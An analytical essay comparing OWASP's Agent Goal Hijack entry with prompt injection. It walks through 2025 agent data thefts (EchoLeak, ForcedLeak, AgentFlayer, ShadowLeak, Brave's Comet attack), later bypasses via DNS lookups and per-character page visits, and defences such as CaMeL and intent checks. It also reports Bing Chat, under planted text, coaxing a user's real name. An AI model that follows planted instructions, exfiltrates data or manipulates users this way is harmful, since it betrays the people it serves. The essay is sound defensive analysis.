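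Which of the five 2025 attacks count as agentic depends on which column defines the term. A definition based on tool calls would cover four, and one that required the data to leave through an action would cover two. Requiring the attacker to replace the user's task would leave only AgentFlayer and possibly Comet, and requiring lasting effects would leave none. People who define the term by different columns will therefore keep disagreeing about whether these were agent attacks.

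### EchoLeak as OWASP's example

EchoLeak is the only attack in the table that falls on the older side, prompt injection, in every column. It is among the weakest 2025 examples of what an agent adds, and Bhavsar and colleagues, who argue for the new category, concede that the target had limited autonomy. OWASP's later boundary also places it on the older side, since the Copilot that Aim attacked searched and wrote an answer, much as a component does.

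There are still reasonable grounds for choosing EchoLeak. It was the best known of the attacks, and Microsoft had confirmed it and published it under a CVE number, which ForcedLeak doesn't appear to have had. A list for busy security teams benefits from an example they have heard of. Sotiropoulos and colleagues also introduce the entry with hidden prompts that "turned copilots into silent exfiltration engines", so they may never have meant it to exclude simple assistants. If so, the problem is their claim that the list addresses AI that takes actions, because its first example is a case in which the AI took hardly any.

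Better examples of ASI01 than the one OWASP chose were public by December 2025. ShadowLeak, which appeared in September with its flaw repaired and its email published, shows an agent using a tool against its user with no browser involved. Brave's attack on Comet chains actions across three websites. AgentFlayer is the most literal "goal hijack". OWASP's poor choice is therefore more a flaw in its illustration of ASI01 than in the entry itself.

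### Does "goal" mean more than "instruction"?

The tests are based on the assumption that an assistant has a goal an attacker can change. *AdversariaL attacK sAfety aLIgnment(ALKALI)* (2025) formally defines goal hijacking in similar terms. A system prompt S gives a model a goal G, and goal hijacking occurs when a malicious input P makes the model perform a different goal G′. The example is again a model that should correct grammar but is told to say something hateful.

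The notation gives no way to find G except by reading the instruction in S. "Correct the grammar", for example, is both the goal and the instruction. If a goal is just an instruction under another name, then changing an agent's goal is the same as getting it to follow the attacker's instructions. Agent Goal Hijack is then prompt injection by definition, as long as the change comes through text that the model reads.

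The word could mean more if it referred to instructions that specify an outcome and leave the steps to the system, rather than instructions that specify the steps. Greshake and colleagues saw this in Bing Chat. Their planted text told the model to get the user's real name without raising suspicion, but didn't say how. In one test the researchers, playing a journalist, asked about the weather. The model then asked about their plans for the next day, their work, and whether they wrote under a pen name. Once it had a name, it invented an exclusive online community and offered a link with a personal code. The researchers concluded that an attacker might only need to outline a goal and the model would work out how to reach it.

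By that measure, Bing Chat in 2023 pursued an attacker's goal more fully than several agents did in 2025. Radware's final email was closer to a set of directions than a goal. It named the tool to use, gave an excuse for retrying and prescribed an encoding, details the researchers had to spell out because vaguer wording kept failing. EchoLeak's email asked for the most sensitive information available and let the model decide what that was, but the model made that decision within a single answer.

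"Goal" can mean more than "instruction", depending on how much the attacker leaves to the model. Whether the system has tools makes little difference. As models get better at planning, attackers will presumably need to spell out less, and "goal hijacking" will then describe attacks better than it described most of those in 2025.

The answer also depends on whose goal is used to define hijacking. Adversa AI measures hijacking against the user's original intent, and Lakera against the agent's understanding of its objective. These definitions lead to different answers for AgentFlayer. The planted text was written to look as if it came from the user, so ChatGPT could be described as still trying to do what the user wanted but being wrong about what that was. This resembles what security researchers call a "confused deputy", a program that is tricked into misusing its authority by someone with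 less.

### When a difference of degree is enough

If the mechanism is the same, the remaining argument for a separate entry is that the consequences are much worse. That argument has some merit, because similar distinctions are accepted elsewhere. Criminal law distinguishes robbery from theft, although every robbery includes a theft, because the use of force makes the crime more serious. Programmers likewise distinguish SQL injection from cross-site scripting, although in both an attacker's text runs as code.

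Those distinctions work because each depends on something one can check, such as whether there was force, or whether the code ran in the database or the browser. There is no similar check for whether an attack is "worse". EchoLeak, with no tool calls, could expose any confidential files the assistant had retrieved to answer a question, while an attack with many steps on an assistant with an empty mailbox would expose nothing. The size of the loss depends at least as much on what the system can read as on how many steps it can take.

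More steps also don't always favour the attacker. Suppose a model follows each planted step 90% of the time, independently of the others. A one-step attack then works 90% of the time, a four-step attack like Brave's about 66% (0.9⁴), and a ten-step attack about 35%. Success probably falls more slowly in practice because agents can retry failed steps, which ShadowLeak exploited. Still, CAISI's low success rate on its longest task fits the pattern. Lakera's description of effects that grow from step to step covers only successful attacks.

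The question about tool calls would make the best dividing line of the five. A vendor can answer it yes or no from its logs, and it separates attacks that only change what the assistant writes from attacks that also make it act. An entry for indirect prompt injection that causes tool calls would be a subset of LLM01 with an aggravating feature, much as robbery is a subset of theft. It would include ForcedLeak (if Noma is right about the extra query), AgentFlayer, ShadowLeak and Comet.

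Even that distinction depends on how a product is built. Copilot's own software ran the search in EchoLeak, whereas in ChatGPT the model requests its searches. Microsoft could redesign Copilot so that the model requests each search, perhaps without users noticing. If the same email then prompted one additional search, EchoLeak would change category. Outsiders can seldom see which design a product uses, and Ravia had to assume how Copilot's retrieval worked even while he was attacking it. OWASP's wording avoids the problem by not mentioning tool calls, which is also why EchoLeak could qualify.

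## Does the name change what defenders should do?

The name matters to a security team mostly because it determines which checklist the team uses. A team that files an attack as prompt injection will look up the measures under LLM01, while one that files it as Agent Goal Hijack will look under ASI01 and find much of the same advice.

OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* lists seven defensive measures, and ASI01 lists nine. Velida's *Preventing Agent Goal Hijack in AI Agents* quotes seven of the nine word for word and paraphrases the other two. Velida, a developer, worked through the ASI01 list to protect a chat agent he had built to answer questions about his Fitbit data.

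| Measure | LLM01 (2025) | ASI01 (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Treat outside text as untrusted and filter it | Yes | Yes, using the LLM01 safeguards |
| Give the system only the access it needs | Yes | Yes |
| Have a person approve high-risk actions | Yes | Yes, and actions that change the goal |
| Attack the system in tests | Yes | Yes, and check that it recovers |
| Set out the model's role and limits in the system prompt | Yes | Yes, and lock the prompt against unapproved changes |
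| Separate and label outside text | Yes | Only through the reference to LLM01 |
| Check the format of the output | Yes | Only through the reference to LLM01 |
| Check the user's and the agent's intent before important actions | No | Yes |
| Attach the goal to every step in a signed "intent capsule" | No | Yes |
| Log normal behaviour and raise an alert when the goal or tool use departs from it | No | Yes |
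| Include agents in the company's insider-threat programme | No | Yes |

The bottom four rows appear only under ASI01. They don't include limiting an agent's autonomy, although TechRepublic reports that OWASP introduced a principle of "least agency" with the agentic list. The older list already had a similar idea under Excessive Agency. Citadelo, a security-testing company, gives the example of a tool that only needs to read email to summarise it but can also send it. OWASP's remedies are to give agents fewer tools and permissions and to have a person approve important actions. These changed little between the 2025 and 2026 editions.

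The older list also now recommends checking before acting. According to Citadelo, its 2026 entry on Misinformation recommends separating the generation of an answer from acting on it, and verifying the claims in between. OWASP meant this for models that get things wrong, but a program that verifies claims before the system acts on them would also stop some hijacked actions.

### The agentic measures applied to the five thefts

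Locking the system prompt would not have prevented any of the five thefts, because none of the attackers is reported to have edited one. Velida's agent loads its prompt once, at startup, from a store that only administrators can change, which protects against an intruder who tampers with the agent's settings. Text planted in an email or web form doesn't change those settings, but competes with the system prompt for influence over the model's output.

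The intent capsule has a similar limit. OWASP calls it an emerging pattern, in which software signs a record of the agent's declared goal, constraints and context, and attaches it to each cycle of work. If someone alters the record, the signature no longer matches. Velida writes that the capsule becomes invalid if the goal drifts partway through, but a model can start following instructions in a stranger's email without the signed record changing. Another component has to compare each proposed action with the record to detect this.

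That comparison is the intent check, the most useful of the four. It would probably have caught AgentFlayer, since summarising a document doesn't require a search for API keys. It would probably also have caught Brave's attack on Comet, where the assistant opened Gmail when asked to summarise a Reddit page. ForcedLeak is less certain, because the employee had told the agent to answer the lead's questions, and a checker would need to judge whether that covered other people's records. ShadowLeak might well have passed, because the user had asked for thorough research and the planted email presented the page visit as part of it. EchoLeak would have passed, since the model took no action that could be checked.

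Monitoring would also have had trouble catching these attacks. Velida suggests an alert when an agent that normally makes one to three tool calls in a turn makes ten or more. AgentFlayer needed only about one search beyond what the user had requested, and Deep Research opens so many pages in a normal session that one more would hardly stand out. An alert can also arrive too late, as one version of the attack on Comet's local files showed.

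Some of these measures are hard to test. LatticeFlow's *OWASP / Agentic Top 10* condenses ASI01 into four controls and attaches automated checks for agents built on a managed service from Anthropic. For the control on untrusted text, one check tests whether the system prompt tells the agent to treat such text as untrusted. An agent can pass that check and still follow malicious instructions in an email, since the warning is just another sentence in the model's input. Another check looks for validation of tool outputs, through which most indirect injections arrive. It always fails because, according to LatticeFlow, the service has no way to add such validation. The control on monitoring for goal drift has no check listed.

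A team that read only OWASP's entry for Agent Goal Hijack would miss some of the more relevant advice. According to LatticeFlow's summary, the advice to limit which outside addresses a tool may contact is under ASI02 (tool misuse), and the advice to separate planning from execution is under ASI08 (cascading failures).

### What the repairs changed

A fix can block the route by which data leaves, limit what the agent may reach or do, or try to make the model stop obeying planted text. The makers' published fixes mostly blocked the route out.

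| Theft | Exit channel | Reach or powers | Later attack on the same maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Reportedly stripped images and the missed form of link from outside mail | Reportedly added options to keep outside mail out of the context | SearchLeak got data out through Bing |
| ForcedLeak | Enforced a list of trusted URLs and regained the domain | Required confirmation for some actions, though none that the theft used | SalesBleed got data out through domain-name lookups |
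| AgentFlayer on ChatGPT | Not published | Not published | ZombieAgent used page visits instead of images |
| ShadowLeak | Let ChatGPT open addresses only exactly as received | None reported | ZombieAgent supplied an address for every character |
| Brave's attack on Comet | Not published | Not published | A calendar invitation reached local files |

The later attacks are evidence against narrow repairs, since Microsoft, Salesforce and OpenAI each closed one route for stolen data to leave and left another open. The repairs still had some value, because they stopped the original thefts and researchers had to do new work to find each bypass. OpenAI's later rule, which checks each address against a record of public ones, is broader and harder to bypass.

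Limits on what an agent can access have a better record, though there are fewer of them. Perplexity's block on local files held after its second fix, and it protects the files even when the model has been fooled. SalesBleed involved no such limit, so an agent processing one web enquiry could query other customers' records. If Salesforce had restricted the agent to the record it was handling, the attacker could have extracted little beyond the enquiry they had sent in. The drawback is that employees could not have the agent compare that enquiry with others.

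No maker described a fix that made its model reliably ignore planted text. OpenAI's training against such instructions didn't stop ShadowLeak. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* explains that filters are a weak substitute because they usually rely on another generative model to spot unwanted patterns, and that model has to interpret the same hostile text as the system it protects.

Velida's agent shows the value and limits of restricting tools. All its tools are read-only, so an attacker who hijacked it couldn't delete anything. Each tool accepts only a properly formed date or page number, and a request can cover at most 365 days or return at most 50 records. But read-only tools don't prevent data theft, and a cap on each request does little if the agent can make another. The more effective restriction is that the tools return only structured health data, such as step counts, with no free text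 that could contain an instruction. A copilot that reads email can't adopt this restriction because people want it to read free text.

### Fixing the plan before reading anything

One defence brings some of this protection to agents that have to read free text. The basic idea is to always keep untrusted material from the model that chooses the agent's actions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, called CaMeL, built by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich.

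Suppose Ana's assistant is now an agent, and she asks it to send Ben the invoice he wanted, adding that his address is in Friday's meeting notes. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. A planning model reads Ana's request and nothing else. It writes a short program to open the notes, extract Ben's address, fetch the invoice and send it.
2. Ordinary software runs the program line by line.
3. When a line requires someone to read the notes, a second model does so. This model has no tools and can return only the kind of value the program asked for, here an email address.
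4. Before any action with consequences, the software checks the values involved against rules the developer has written in code.

If an outsider has hidden an instruction in the notes to find the alarm code and send it somewhere, the second model may be fooled, but it cannot send anything. The planning model never reads the instruction, so the program contains no line that looks for the alarm code.

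Even with a fixed plan, the planted text could make the second model return the attacker's address instead of Ben's, and the correct program would then send the invoice to the wrong person. Willison proposed a similar division between two models in 2023, but CaMeL's designers pointed out that it left this problem open. CaMeL labels every value with where it came from and who may read it, and a value computed from others inherits their labels. In Ana's case, the labels show that the recipient's address came from the meeting notes and that the invoice isn't meant for strangers, so the software stops and asks her. She can then see that she doesn't recognise the address.

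Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks that CAISI also used. It completed 77% of the tasks with the security guarantee in force, against 84% for the same kind of agent without the defence, a loss of about one in twelve. The median task used nearly three times as many tokens, the units of text by which providers charge. An earlier version of the paper reported 67%, so the loss depends partly on the state of the software.

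The provable guarantee covers only actions that the developer's rules forbid, so it is only as good as those rules. It doesn't stop planted text from making a summary false, because a false summary breaks no rule about where data may go. Information can also escape through the pattern of permitted actions, such as the number of times a program opens a harmless page, much as ZombieAgent spelled out data through a sequence of visits. And if the software asks for confirmation too often, people will start to approve without reading.

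Applied to the five thefts, the design gives different results:

- **AgentFlayer.** A plan to summarise one uploaded document contains no search of Google Drive, so the keys stay where they are.
- **Brave's attack on Comet.** A plan to summarise a page doesn't include opening Gmail, logging in to Perplexity or posting a comment.
- **ForcedLeak.** The plan would fetch the one lead the employee named. The lead's text could not add a query for the others. The employee did ask the agent to answer the lead's questions, though, and a plan written before anyone has read the questions may not be able to answer them.
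- **ShadowLeak.** Here the plan alone might fail, because a request for thorough research could reasonably include opening pages mentioned in the mail. The labels would stop the theft, since the address of the page would contain an employee's details taken from a private message.
- **EchoLeak.** The plan would be to search, summarise and display, which is what Copilot did. The second model could still read the email next to confidential files and write the image into its summary. The theft would fail only if the developer treated displaying the answer as an action and forbade private data in the address of an outside image.

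CaMeL would therefore have stopped the four thefts in which planted text caused, or probably caused, tool calls. It would have needed an extra rule for the attack that OWASP chose to illustrate ASI01, where filtering every outside image out of Copilot's answers would have been a much simpler defense. CaMeL would also have badly impaired Deep Research, because Deep Research reads one source to decide what to look for next.

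Browser agents have the same difficulty in a stronger form, since they normally look at the screen before each click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster et al., 2026) tried to adapt the design to agents that operate a computer. The planner writes the whole plan in advance, with branches for what the screen might show. On a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, this kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models, a far larger loss than CaMeL's on AgentDojo. The paper also describes a new weakness called branch steering, in which an attacker who can't add a step to the plan changes what is on the screen so that the agent takes a legitimate branch at the wrong moment.

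### What browser makers do

Browser makers have mostly chosen measures that are less burdensome for users. Google described its approach for Chrome in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (December 2025). A separate model checks whether each proposed action serves the user's request. It receives a description of the action but none of the page's raw text, so a hostile page has little chance to influence it. Chrome also restricts the agent to sites relevant to the task and asks the user before purchases, payments and messages. This approach combines something close to the intent check in ASI01 with a limit on the agent's reach. These measures didn't stop Zenity's attack on Gemini in Chrome in 2026.

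Another measure is to run the agent without the user's logins. OpenAI's Atlas, now retired, offered a logged-out mode, and Brave put its own agentic browsing in a separate profile with separate cookies. Either would have stopped Brave's attack on Comet, since the assistant would have found no open Gmail account. But people want these browsers largely because they can act in their accounts.

Asking the user to confirm actions helps against only some of these attacks. If Comet had asked before posting to Reddit, the user would have seen their own email address and a login code in a comment they hadn't written. Confirmation would not have helped against ShadowLeak unless the agent asked before every page visit, which would make a research tool unusable. Perplexity said in October 2025 that Comet would seek confirmation for sensitive actions, and it combined this with filters and reminders to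 the model to keep to the user's request.

Anthropic has published unusually specific attack rates. When it introduced Claude for Chrome in August 2025, it reported that attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without its new defences and 11.2% with them, across 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. In November 2025, it reported a rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 in the browser, against an automated attacker that tried and combined techniques known to work. The second test is more informative because the attacker could adapt, as in CAISI's tests. The two results aren't directly comparable because both the model and the test changed, and Anthropic has since replaced Opus 4.5.

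Anthropic called a 1% attack success rate a meaningful risk and said that no browser agent is immune. Zenity's 2026 attack, which got Claude in Chrome to leak an inbox, supports that caution. OpenAI's published success rate for the ShadowLeak email covers one attack, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's average over many attacks.

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), similarly concludes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be. In its 2025 entry on prompt injection, OWASP said only that it was unclear whether any foolproof prevention existed.

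By August 2026, OWASP had gone further with a new entry for Prompt Injection, which advises designers to assume that the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail, and to limit what the model may do and what its outputs may reach, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Citadelo adds that cleaning the input is still worthwhile but is now a lower priority. The advice on prompt injection now covers most of what a defender of an agent would want from the advice on agent goal hijacking. Mend.io, which sells application-security tools, suggests that companies sort their AI systems by what they can do before deciding which list applies, asking whether each system can call tools, whether it carries memory between sessions and what it can write to. Given EchoLeak, it also seems worth asking whether the software that displays the answer will fetch a web address the model has written.
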